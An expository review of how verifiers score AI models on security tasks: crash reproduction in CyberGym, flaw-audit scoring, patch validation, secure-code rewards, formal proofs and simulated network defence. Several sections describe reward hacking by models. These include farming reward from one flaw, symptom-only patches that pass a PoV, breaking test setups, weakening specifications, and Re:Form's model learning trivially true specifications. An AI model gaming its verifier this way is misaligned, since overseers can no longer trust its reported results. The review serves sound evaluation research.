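Wang and colleagues reason that the two versions differ by the patch, so an input that crashes only the older one must depend on what the patch removed. To make the versions as similar as possible, they searched the changes from the last day before OSS-Fuzz registered the repair and picked the one that stopped the known crash. They conclude that a passing input "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability that the patch addresses."

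That conclusion holds only if the patch removes the whole flaw and no other difference between the versions affects whether the input causes a crash. Either condition can fail. Wang and colleagues found that some of the models' inputs crashed the patched version, or even the latest one. By investigating these crashes, they discovered more than a dozen incomplete patches and ten previously unknown flaws.

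*MiMo-V2.6*, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, rejects the differential check because a correct input can crash both versions and earn nothing if the patch is incomplete, and because differences unrelated to the flaw can change the verdict. The developers had already ruled out using models as judges because they considered them inconsistent.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, measured how common these errors are. They examined the final inputs from one complete run of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI. To determine which flaw caused each crash, they compared it with the reference crash that OSS-Fuzz had recorded for the task.

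The comparison used the call stack, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, each below the one it had called. Each entry is called a frame. Ding and Wu counted an input as triggering the intended flaw if it passed the differential check and its error type and top three frames matched the reference. In almost all other cases, a language model traced the cause through the source code.

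| Judged cause of the crash | Passed the differential check | Failed because both versions crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw | 1,187 | 20 |
| Another flaw | 89 | 124 |
| Not enough evidence | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 1,286 | 149 |

In the other 72 tasks, the model did not crash the flawed version. GLM-5.3 therefore succeeded on 85.3 percent of the tasks by the differential check, or 78.8 percent if only judged hits count. Both are far above the roughly 20 percent that the best models reached when Wang and colleagues published the tasks.

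The check accepted 89 of the 213 inputs that triggered the wrong flaw, or 42 percent, so it was just slightly better than a coin toss at recognising a wrong crash. Even so, only about 7 percent of all accepted inputs had triggered the wrong flaw, mostly because GLM-5.3 usually hit the right one. The check wrongly rejected 20 of the 1,207 correct inputs, a much lower error rate. These numbers need some caution, because they come from one run of one model and nobody has independently validated the judgments. A weaker model would also probably fail more often by crashing nothing, which the check handles correctly.

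One of the false accepts involved HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on a page. The intended flaw was in the code for reading one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the library. The input passed only because the fixed version also included an unrelated repair to that part.

The opposite happened in a task about rawspeed, a library for reading photographs. The patch added a missing check to one branch of the code but not to a similar branch beside it. GLM-5.3's input crashed the flawed version in the expected place, but it received no credit because it also crashed the patched version, apparently through the branch that still lacked the check.

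Some errors arose before the verifier ran. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks. In 110 of them, the description and the patch agreed with each other but pointed to a different flaw from the one behind the reference crash. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of these 110 tasks, 28 of them by triggering a flaw other than the reference one. It may have been following the description, and if so, it would be unfair to call these passes false accepts. In tasks with no inconsistency, a smaller share of passing inputs triggered another flaw (39 of 1,052).

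### Matching the error type and location

Xiaomi's developers compare the model's crash with the known one instead of running a fixed version. They extract the error type and the topmost frame in the project's own code from the sanitizer's report on the known crash. An error type might be a heap buffer overflow, in which the program reads or writes beyond a block of memory it has reserved. The verifier runs the model's input, extracts the same two items from the new report, and accepts the input only if both match. The comparison is deterministic and takes hardly any computing power beyond the run itself.

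The developers also write the instruction from the same report. The instruction states the type of error and the function in which the crash must occur, so it cannot describe a different flaw from the one the verifier checks. *MiMo-V2.6* criticises CyberGym's descriptions as often too broad or wrong. Ding and Wu support a milder version of this criticism. They found faulty descriptions in about 150 tasks, or 10 percent, but they counted a description as too broad only if it also fitted another flaw that survived the patch.

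Xiaomi's rule can also be wrong, because a program may crash in a different function from the one that contains the flaw. In an example from *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), a faulty function called "format" damages a piece of text and passes it to "prepare", which passes it to "output", where the program crashes. The flaw is in "format", but the top frame is "output". If another faulty function also passes damaged text to "prepare", the program will crash in "output" again. If the error type is also the same, Xiaomi's rule will treat the two flaws as one.

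Comparing more frames would separate these two flaws, but it can also separate crashes caused by the same flaw, so no fixed number of frames is right for every program. Suppose two functions call "format". The top three frames are the same in both cases, so comparing three frames correctly gives a count of one flaw. Comparing five would include the callers and give a count of two.

Crashes often occur far from their cause. *RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan et al., 2026) reproduced 1,954 crashes in C and C++ software and compared them with the developers' fixes. In half of the cases, the fix did not touch the file where the program crashed. The researchers also applied the parts of each fix one at a time to see whether any part stopped the crash on its own. In 1,162 cases, they found such a part and could tell which function it changed. In 413 of these, that function was not on the call stack.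 A change that stops a crash isn't always made where the original mistake is, so these figures only approximate the distance.

One flaw can also crash a program in several places, and then the rule may reject an input that triggered the right flaw. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* collected a very large number of crashing inputs for one program and traced them to nine flaws by testing successive repairs. Grouping the crashes by their top three frames produced 595 groups, and crashes from a single flaw appeared in 362 of them. About 16 percent of the groups mixed crashes from different flaws. A comparison in *GPTrace* (2025) likewise found that grouping by identical stack traces rarely merges different flaws but often splits a single one.

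Ding and Wu's results suggest how much this might matter for inputs that a model writes. Of the 1,187 accepted inputs that they judged to be hits, 782 matched the reference crash in error type and top three frames, while the other 405 did not match or could not be compared in this way. Xiaomi's rule compares only one frame, so it would reject some of these inputs, but fewer than 405. In one task, the input's crash had a different top frame from the reference crash, although the same memory-handling mistake caused both. In another, the error types differed because the program's failure to check for negative lengths caused a failed memory request in the reference run but an invalid copy in GLM-5.3's run.

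Whether these would be false rejects depends on the instruction. CyberGym requires an input that triggers the described flaw, so triggering it in an unexpected place is a valid solution, whereas Xiaomi requires a particular error in a particular function, so a crash elsewhere is not. The rule is therefore almost exact for Xiaomi's task. Its weakness is that the model learns to reproduce a known crash, which is usually but not always the same as triggering a known flaw.

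This is probably a good tradeoff for training, because the model has access in advance to what the verifier will accept, and the verdict doesn't depend on unrelated changes in a later version. But there is little direct evidence for it. *MiMo-V2.6* supports the rule with an argument about its design rather than a measured error rate. Security tasks made up only 4 percent of the tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, so its overall improvement is almost no evidence of how well this reward works.

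### Grading an audit of a whole program

Brumley objects to tasks built around a single flaw, however the verifier identifies it. If the model knows in advance which function contains the flaw, it no longer has to reason about the whole program, and that function may be short enough to read at once. If the verifier accepts any crash, the model can keep returning to the easiest flaw and never learn to find the others. If the verifier accepts only the flaw that whoever wrote the task knew about, it rejects other real flaws that the model finds.

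Task authors cannot avoid the problem by limiting a program to one flaw, because they may not know about every flaw in it. Brumley led the team that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and later designed the scoring for its AIxCC competition. By Brumley's account, half of the hand-made programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge contained flaws the organisers did not know about, despite a $60 million budget. In AIxCC, competitors found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

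Brumley therefore proposes a different task, which asks the model to audit the program and submit a PoV for every flaw it can find. The verifier runs each submission and sorts the successful ones into distinct flaws. It then adds any that were not on the author's list. Brumley calls the enlarged list D*. Two measures determine the score:

- Precision is the number of distinct flaws found, divided by the number of submissions.
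- Recall is the number of distinct flaws found, divided by the number of flaws in D*.

Recall rewards a thorough search, and precision discourages the model from submitting many inputs in the hope that some will work. Brumley describes multiplying the two but gives no complete formula.

Suppose the author of a task knows of two flaws in a program, A and C. A model makes four submissions.

| Submission | Result | Flaw |
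|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crash | A |
| 2 | Crash | A again |
| 3 | Crash | B, which the author did not know about |
| 4 | No crash | None |

The model has found two distinct flaws, A and B. D* contains A, B and C, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and their product is 0.33. Without submission 3, D* would contain only A and C, precision would be 1/3, recall 1/2 and the product 0.17, so finding the unforeseen flaw doubles the score. A verifier with a fixed list would treat submission 3 as a failure. Precision would then be 1/4 and the product 0.13, which is lower than the 0.17 the model would get by leaving submission 3 out.

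Precision should count distinct flaws. Brumley's talk defines it as the number found divided by the number submitted, which could also mean the share of submissions that work. That share is 3/4 here, because submission 2 does cause a crash, and the product would be 0.50. Leaving out submission 2 would lower the product to 0.44, so the model would be rewarded for submitting the same flaw again. When precision counts distinct flaws, leaving out the duplicate raises the product from 0.33 to 0.44.

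The score also depends on whether the verifier detects that submissions 1 and 2 share a flaw and that submission 3 does not. Brumley's verifier checks this by comparing call stacks, as software companies do to sort customers' crash reports. It is therefore prone to the same errors as Xiaomi's rule, and here those errors directly affect the reward.

| How the verifier groups the crashes | Flaws counted as found | Flaws in D* | Precision | Recall | Product |
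|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 2 | 3 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| Treats the two crashes from A as separate flaws | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.56 |
| Treats A and B as the same flaw | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.13 |

Counting one flaw as two is the more worrying error, because it is common and a model can learn to cause it. If a single flaw can produce hundreds of different call stacks, as in the 2018 experiment, a model could collect reward by triggering the same easy flaw along many paths, which is the behaviour Brumley wants to prevent. The same uncertainty affects studies that use call stacks only for counting. For example, *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) counts each distinct combination of sanitizer, crash type and top three frames as a confirmed vulnerability, so its total may be higher than the number of flaws.

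If a model has found every known flaw without a wasted submission, adding a new discovery to the list does not raise its score. Its precision and recall are already perfect, and the discovery adds one to the numerator and denominator of each. Under GRPO, the discovery gives the model an advantage only if the other attempts in the group are also scored against the longer list, which lowers their recall. The score is also undefined when a model submits nothing, because precision would be zero divided by zero. That case matters because Brumley wants the model to consider that a program may have no flaws, and so does not tell it how many to expect.

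The audit is closer to real security work than reproducing a known crash, and it is the only one of these crash-based schemes that credits a model for finding a flaw nobody had foreseen. But Brumley's talk included no experiment comparing models trained on audits with models trained on single flaws, so the claim that audits teach models more remains untested.

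## Checking that a flaw is gone: patches and formal proof

An attack needs only one way to trigger a flaw, but a patch has to block all of them, as *PoCo* (2025) points out in a study of attacks on smart contracts. Running the code is therefore a weaker check on a patch than on an attack, because a run without a crash shows only that one input is harmless. A verifier that accepts a patch after such runs is assuming that the inputs it didn't try are harmless too.

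People also write faulty patches. *SoK* (2025), a review of automated vulnerability repair, cites a finding that about 12 percent of security patches are defective. About 7 percent do not fully fix the flaw, and 5 percent introduce a new one.

### The usual patch verifier

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, describe a typical patch verifier, which they built into a repair system called Kumushi. It has three steps:

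1. Compile the patched program with a sanitizer. A patch that breaks the build fails here.
2. Run the original proof of vulnerability (PoV) again. The patch fails if the program still crashes.
3. Run the project's existing tests. The patch fails if it breaks something they cover.

The third step is necessary because deleting the affected feature would also stop the crash. If any step fails, Kumushi returns the error output to the model, which can revise the patch and try again.

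This procedure is weak because it includes only one input known to trigger the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language. Its compiler turns a program into simple instructions, which a second component executes. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, and the second component relies on this. A mistake in one condition made the compiler skip the packing in some cases. The second component then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory outside the permitted area.

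The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the place where the program crashed, that the value was an array. This stopped the PoV from crashing the program, but the compiler still produced the wrong instructions. Similar calls to another function could still read out of bounds. If the first argument was an array, the check had no effect, and the program silently used the wrong arguments.

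A patch can also remove the crash but break the feature. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP's range() function, which produces a sequence of values. Calling it with the number 9.9 and the text "0" crashed the interpreter, because the function tried to read a number as text. The developers' patch treats both values as numbers and returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The automatically generated patch raises an error for this valid call, yet it passed the PoV and all of PHP's existing tests.

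The developers had added a test for the correct sequence along with their patch, and this test exposes the problem. Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects where the developers had also added tests with their patches. They found that more than 40 percent of the generated patches that passed the PoV and the old tests failed the new ones.

### How often the cause remains

Wang and colleagues tested patches for 178 flaws in C and C++ programs more thoroughly. They first fuzzed each program for 12 hours, starting from the original PoV, to find other inputs that crashed it. For the patches that also stopped all of these crashes, three raters with security research experience judged whether each one repaired the underlying mistake or only treated a symptom. The table shows the results for Kumushi and for Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, both using the same model.

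| Outcome | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the usual three steps | 174 | 175 |
| Of these, failed on another crashing input | 21 | 23 |
| Of these, passed but treated only a symptom | 34 | 23 |
| Of these, repaired the cause | 119 | 129 |

The usual verifier would have rewarded all 349 patches, but only 71 percent of them repaired the cause. Some of the other 29 percent may not be failures, because fuzzing can find a different flaw that the patch was never meant to fix, and a patch that treats a symptom may still block every practical attack. The raters also disagreed fairly often. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 81 percent of Codex's patches and 86 percent of Kumushi's.

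Even with the extra inputs, the two systems passed the automatic checks on almost the same number of flaws, 153 and 152. But when raters compared the patches for the 144 flaws that both had passed, they preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, with 37 ties. A reward based on these checks would not have reinforced whatever made Kumushi's patches better.

It might even teach a model to patch code on the call stack at the crash when the repair belongs elsewhere. In an existing set of 300 repair tasks, Shen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on that stack. For 92 tasks, the developers had made their repair outside the call stack, but in 64 percent of these the agent still changed a function on it and passed the PoV.

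Adding a check where the program crashed works on many tasks, so training could reinforce it. It is more like the word "python" in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues than the one-off wrong programs that did little harm in Zhang's experiments. However, none of these repair studies trained a model with the faulty verifier, so this is still a prediction.

### More PoVs for the same flaw

The obvious remedy is to test each patch against several PoVs that share a cause. *ContraFix* (2026), for example, accepts a patch only if it also stops all available variants of the original crash. However, it is difficult to ensure that the variants belong to the same flaw.

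In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) selected variants by comparing results on the flawed version and the official fix. They kept a functionality test only if both versions passed it. This produced 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests for 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses language models.

For 41 of these vulnerabilities, an attack has to go through the language model, for example by getting it to write a harmful database query. The researchers tested five repair agents on these 41. Depending on the agent, 27 to 44 percent of the failed attempts kept the software working but left an attack open, and 11 to 25 percent blocked the attacks but broke the software. One patch, for instance, rejected every database query that contained certain dangerous words, including harmless queries that used "attach" as a name.

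PatchBench combines extra PoVs with stricter tests of normal behaviour. Its 213 tasks all involve flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions on the call stack, so adding a check at the crash site is unlikely to be enough. Once patched, the program must no longer crash on a set of inputs found by fuzzing. On harmless inputs, it must run without sanitizer errors and end in the same state as a version with a reference repair. It must also pass the project's working unit tests.

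The three best of 11 agents passed the original PoV in more than 97 percent of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75 and 82 percent with several PoVs, and to roughly half with the tests of normal behaviour. Across all the agents, testing only the original PoV inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. The inflation would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of flaws, since Shen and colleagues picked flaws where shortcuts fail.

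They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, because agents may remember published patches. In the older set of tasks, about a quarter of agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' own. No test of behaviour can detect a remembered patch, since it works as well as one the model devised itself.

### Attacking the patch

A fixed list of PoVs can miss mistakes particular to a new patch. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) therefore has a model attack each patch. One agent writes a PoV, and another changes the program until the PoV no longer works. The first agent then looks for a different way to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it succeeds, the patch must also block the new PoV, and the process repeats for up to four rounds.

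In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent found a new PoV after the patch had blocked the original one. The success rate did not fall in later rounds, although only eight runs reached the fourth. The 41 percent is an upper bound, because the software confirmed that each new PoV worked but not that it differed from the earlier ones in any important way.

The verifier in *P2Patch* classifies each PoV run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. The third verdict matters because a PoV also has no effect if the program fails to build or the test setup is missing. A verifier with only two verdicts could count such a run as a successful repair, and a model could earn the reward by breaking the setup. *P2Patch* gives no credit for inconclusive runs and restores the PoV files if the patching agent changes them.

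Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the final patches with PoVs that neither agent had seen. Of these, 324 worked on the flawed version but not after the official fix. Averaged over the vulnerabilities, the patches blocked 78.1 percent of the PoVs with a single repair attempt and 84.7 percent with the full process.

Another 66 PoVs still worked after the official fix. The method of Ma, Rong and colleagues cannot detect such failures because it discards any variant that the official fix doesn't block. The full process raised the share blocked from 42.1 to 62.5 percent. In one library for unpacking archives, the official fix of 2016 checked too loosely where extracted files would end up, and the developers did not close the gap until more than nine years later.

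The full process cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. For a group of 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, the total would be about $33 instead of $7. PoVs from fuzzing are cheaper to use in training, because the trainers can generate them once and run them on every attempt. Neither method can prove that no attack remains, and Iranmanesh and colleagues describe their own result as "bounded hardening, not proof."

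### When stricter tests reject good patches

Wang and colleagues call the usual checks "complete but not sound", meaning that a good patch will pass but a bad one may pass too. However, a good patch can also fail, because a test written for one repair may reject a different correct one.

This happened in PatchEval's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), which covers 230 vulnerabilities. Its developers had adapted some PoV tests from the projects' own tests, and these depended on the details of particular patches. In July 2026 they released revised tests to reduce false rejects. The best agent listed, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, passes 193 of the 230. The new developer tests that Yu and colleagues used could have the same problem, since they may reflect a project's conventions as well as its security needs.

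Comparing a patch with a reference repair raises a similar difficulty. A difference from the reference may not be an error, because often nobody has specified what the program should do with an unusual input. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 patches for ordinary bugs that had already passed a benchmark's tests. Running all of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Generated tests found suspicious differences from the reference repair in 260, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. When the researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

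### Rewarding secure code

When a model writes new code, there is no known flaw and no PoV to rerun, so the verifier has to look for types of flaw that its designers expected. It can scan the source code for insecure patterns (static analysis) or run the code and test how it behaves.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) rewards a model when its code passes tests and reduces the reward if Bandit, a static analyser for Python, reports a serious problem such as weak cryptography. The reward includes partial credit because few of the generated programs passed every test.

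Static analysis is convenient because nobody has to write an attack for each task, but it misses any flaw that matches none of its rules. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study of code from GitHub Copilot in which the analyser CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18 percent of samples and people found it in 74 percent. Static analysis would also report no flaws in an empty program.

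Tests that run the code can check an effect directly. *SPLASH* (2026) gives the example of a function that stores passwords in scrambled form, as hashes. A secure function mixes in a random value each time, so that two users with the same password have different hashes. The test hashes one password twice and checks that the results differ. Any correct implementation passes, whichever library the programmer used.

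The test still covers only one property. It would pass a function that adds a random value but uses a hashing method that is easy to reverse by guessing. It would also pass a function that returns random text, although nobody could log in afterwards. A functional test would catch the random text but not the weak hashing method.

For this reason, a score has to combine security and function carefully. Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Of these, 60 work, and 30 of the working programs are also secure. After a change to the method, only 40 work, but 28 of those are secure.

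| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 60% | 40% |
| Working programs that are secure | 50% | 70% |
| All programs that work and are secure | 30% | 28% |

The user gets fewer good programs in the second row, even though it looks like a large improvement. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, found this pattern in practice. One method had the highest share of secure programs among those that worked, but often because it broke code that had worked before. It had no statistically significant effect on the share of programs that were both working and secure for either model tested.

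There is less evidence about which kind of reward trains better models. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards from running the code with rewards from static checking on general programming tasks. Running the code gave the best peak result for one model, raising its score on a standard benchmark from 0.884 to 0.915, while static checking did better for the other three. But these benchmarks measured whether the code worked, and static checking could easily be a worse guide to whether it resists attack.

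Measured security gains are modest so far. *SecPI* (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models to consider security as they write code and found a small but consistent improvement over asking for secure code in the prompt. On BaxBench, where models write complete web services, few programs both worked and were secure even after this training.

Leading models have the same problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities, with hidden tests for function and security. Most of the code worked, but the best agent's code was both working and secure in only 25 percent of tasks.

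### Proving a property for every input

A formal proof avoids the problem of untested inputs, because it covers all of them at once. Instead of running the program, a verifier of this kind reasons about what the code can do. It needs three things:

- The specification defines what the program must guarantee. A precondition limits the inputs, and a postcondition describes the required result.
- The implementation is the code that runs.
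- The proof annotations are intermediate facts that help the verifier connect the code to the specification.

In languages such as Dafny, programmers write all three together. The verifier turns them into logical statements called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one.

Suppose the task is to sort a list a into a new list b. A first attempt at the postcondition might be that b is in order:

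for all positions i < j in b, b[i] ≤ b[j].

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The verifier would correctly certify a useless program. The specification must also require b to contain the same items as a. Even that requirement must be worded carefully, as the possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3] show.

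| Output | In order | Same values | Same values, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

The full postcondition requires that b is in order and that every value occurs in b exactly as often as in a. Only the last output satisfies both conditions. If the second condition required only that a and b contain the same values, a program could drop duplicates.

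The proof usually needs a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. For a simple sorting method, the invariant could be that after k steps the first k items are in order and the whole list still contains the original items. The verifier proves that this is true when k is 0 and that each step preserves it. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant is the required postcondition.

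A formal verifier can also reject a correct program if the invariant is missing or too weak, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes. These false rejects depend on how well the model writes proofs.

### Training a model with a proof as the reward

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a verifier as a reward. The model receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof annotations. It has up to 20 turns to submit versions and read the verifier's error messages. In an easier form of the task, the model is given the code and writes only the annotations.

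Few early attempts produce a complete proof, so Ma and colleagues give partial credit. They sort the proof obligations into five categories: preconditions, postconditions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. If a category c has N obligations and the verifier reports e failures, its score r is (N − e)/N, with a minimum of zero. The partial credit Ω is the weighted average over the categories that the task includes:

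Ω = Σ w r / Σ w.

When the model writes the code, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety has a weight of 0.5. Suppose a task has two postcondition obligations and four safety obligations. An attempt that fails only one postcondition obligation scores Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.67. The researchers fix the number of obligations in advance, so the model can't raise its score by adding trivial ones.

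A model could also cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for such assumptions. The full score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof contains a forbidden assumption) + 2 (if the verifier accepts the program and the audit finds no cheating).

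A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. Changing the specification brings the score to 0 or less, and using a forbidden assumption brings it to −2 or less. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, so the model scores higher for an honest attempt than for giving up, and lower for faking a proof.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on DafnyBench, a collection of textbook algorithms and small libraries, and on SWE-Proof, whose programs represent changes to real Python projects and are checked with Nagini, a Python verifier. They also tested the DafnyBench-trained model with Verus, a Rust verifier that was not used in its training.

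| Share of unseen tasks fully proved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, annotations only | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof, code and proof | 56.3% | 100% |
| SWE-Proof, annotations only | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| Verus, code and proof | 17.2% | 36.6% |
| Verus, annotations only | 9.5% | 13.1% |

Partial credit accounts for much of the gain on DafnyBench. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise the same settings, the model reached only 71.0 percent when it wrote both code and proof. When it wrote only annotations, it reached 75.2 percent, almost as high as with partial credit.

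The figures for writing code and proof reflect help from a second model, trained only on annotations, which could complete the first model's proofs. Without the second model, the DafnyBench result was 88.7 percent. The researchers also reported results for the version of each model that did best on the unseen tasks, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new tasks.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, a leading general model, proved 97.6 percent of the DafnyBench tasks that required code and 95.4 percent of those that required only annotations. The trained model was therefore close to Opus 4.7 at writing verified code but well behind it at completing proofs for existing code.

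### Gaps in the specification

A formal proof shows only that code meets its specification, so a flaw can remain if the specification is weak or wrong. This problem is especially clear when the model writes the specification itself. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model was rewarded when its specification was consistent with the given code, and it learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true. To discourage this, the developers added another reward based on the logical relation between specifications.

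People also write incomplete specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) includes an example method that returns the largest number in an array. Its postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The numbers cannot be negative, so a method that returned their sum would also satisfy the postcondition. The specification also needs to require that the result is one of the elements.

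Ma and colleagues answer part of the objection by supplying the specification and rejecting any change to it. This prevents the model from substituting an easier specification, but it doesn't help with requirements that the original author forgot. *SpecRL* addresses those by using tests to reward complete specifications. In the sorting example, a test could pair the input [3, 1, 3] with the wrong output [1, 3]. A specification that allows this pair is incomplete.

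This is probably the best available reply, although it shares some of the limits of testing, since a finite set of wrong outputs can expose a gap in a specification but can't show that there are none. Tests and proofs still fail in different ways. If a test suite omits an input, the program may misbehave on it even though everyone agrees what it should do. A proof rules that out for every property in the specification, so the remaining risk is that the specification omits a property. People can look for omissions by reading the specification, which is easier when it is short. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

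The objection is also weaker for memory errors, the flaws that most patch verifiers test for. The rule against reading outside an array is the same for every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each task. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites a study that applied formal checks to 331,000 C programs written by language models and found at least 62 percent of them vulnerable.

However, a general rule of this kind is not enough for every patch. A proof that mruby never reads outside an array would rule out the crashes in the earlier example, but not the silent use of the wrong arguments. Ruling that out would require a specification of how the compiler should pass arguments. Other security properties are even easier to leave out of a specification. For example, a proof that a program accepts only the correct password may not cover whether its response time reveals how much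 of a guess was right.

The program in the proof may also differ from the one that people use. In SWE-Proof, the verifier checks a small Python program that represents the required behaviour, not the project's own code. Ma and colleagues took a model they had already trained to write verified code and asked it to repair the real project as well. It produced a full proof in 76.1 percent of attempts but a repair that passed the project's hidden tests in only 59.6 percent, so at least 16 percent of attempts combined a valid proof with a failed repair. Further training on this combined task raised the rate of full proofs to 88.1 percent and of successful repairs to 72.5 percent, but the researchers still needed ordinary tests to check whether the real software worked.

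## Checking actions in a simulated network or terminal

SWE-Proof replaced real projects with small programs that represented them. Some researchers go further and replace a whole computer network with a simulation, which calculates how a system would respond without running it. An emulation, by contrast, runs real software on virtual machines or in containers, as most of the attack and patch tasks described so far do.

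Li and colleagues distinguish symbolic environments, which follow explicit rules or code, from neural ones, in which a trained model predicts the response. In a symbolic environment, a program can calculate the score exactly, but the score applies only to the simulated network. When a language model simulates the computer, even the record of what happened can be wrong.

### A network made of rules

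CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is a rule-based simulator for training network defenders. Since 2021, The Technical Cooperation Program, whose members include the United States and the United Kingdom, has used it for public competitions called the CAGE Challenges.

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early version with 13 machines. The defender receives four bits for each machine, 52 in total, which show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited that machine and their level of access to it. At each step the defender can examine a machine, stop malicious processes on it or restore it to a clean state. The rules then determine the result and update the network.

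TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* is more elaborate, with five defenders protecting different parts of a network whose size varies between attempts. Simulated users work on every machine, sometimes set off false alerts and occasionally let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. Each attempt lasts 500 steps. Examining a machine takes two steps and restoring it takes five.

The defenders' score starts at zero and can only fall. They lose points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. The penalties depend on the zone and the current military mission.

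Suppose the attacker controls a machine in a zone with an active mission, where there is a 10-point penalty each time the user tries to work and can't, and each time the attacker disrupts the machine. Restoring the machine takes five steps, during which the user can't work. If the user tries to work in two of those steps, the penalty for restoring is 20 points. If the attacker would otherwise disrupt the machine three times, the penalty for doing nothing is 30 points, so restoring is better. Before the missions start, each penalty is 1 point, so the totals are 2 and 3.

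The program can compute such a score without error because it holds the complete state of the network, including what the defenders cannot see. The defenders in this research are usually small neural networks trained from scratch, not language models.

### Errors in the scoring rules

The code may not implement the rules that the designers intended. *CybORG++* (2024) found such a bug in the second CAGE Challenge. The reward was supposed to depend on how many machines the attacker had exploited, but only some types of exploit reliably affected it. A defender could therefore let other attacks through without receiving the full penalty, which is effectively a false accept.

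Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found a less obvious problem in the fourth challenge. The simulator deducts 1 point for every restoration a defender orders, although the published penalty tables don't list this deduction. In the example above, a defender that restores before the missions start therefore loses 3 points instead of 2, the same as if it had done nothing.

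The simulator also discards any order to a defender that is still carrying out an earlier action. It gives no error message, and if the discarded order was a restoration, it still deducts the point. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders researchers usually use for comparison, avoid this by waiting. When Rice and colleagues switched off the waiting in H-MARL, its average score fell from −136 to −282. The simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 runs with or without the waiting, so the whole drop came from points deducted for discarded restorations.

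The hidden charge also affects comparisons between defenders that do wait, accounting for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Random variation affects comparisons too, because the official script fixes the environment's random choices but not the defender's. KEEP's average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the competition's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their order could easily be due to chance.

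### Scripted attackers and unrealistic users

Fixing the scoring wouldn't make the simulated network realistic. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, divides the difference between a simulator and a real network into two gaps. The virtualisation gap covers the machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap covers what the defender can observe and do, how its steps correspond to real time, and what it earns points for.

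If the simulator has no realistic users, the defender may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic. If the attacker is predictable, the defender may learn to beat only that attacker. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) also warn in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that detailed reward schemes, which combine many penalties and incentives, can push defenders towards riskier strategies.

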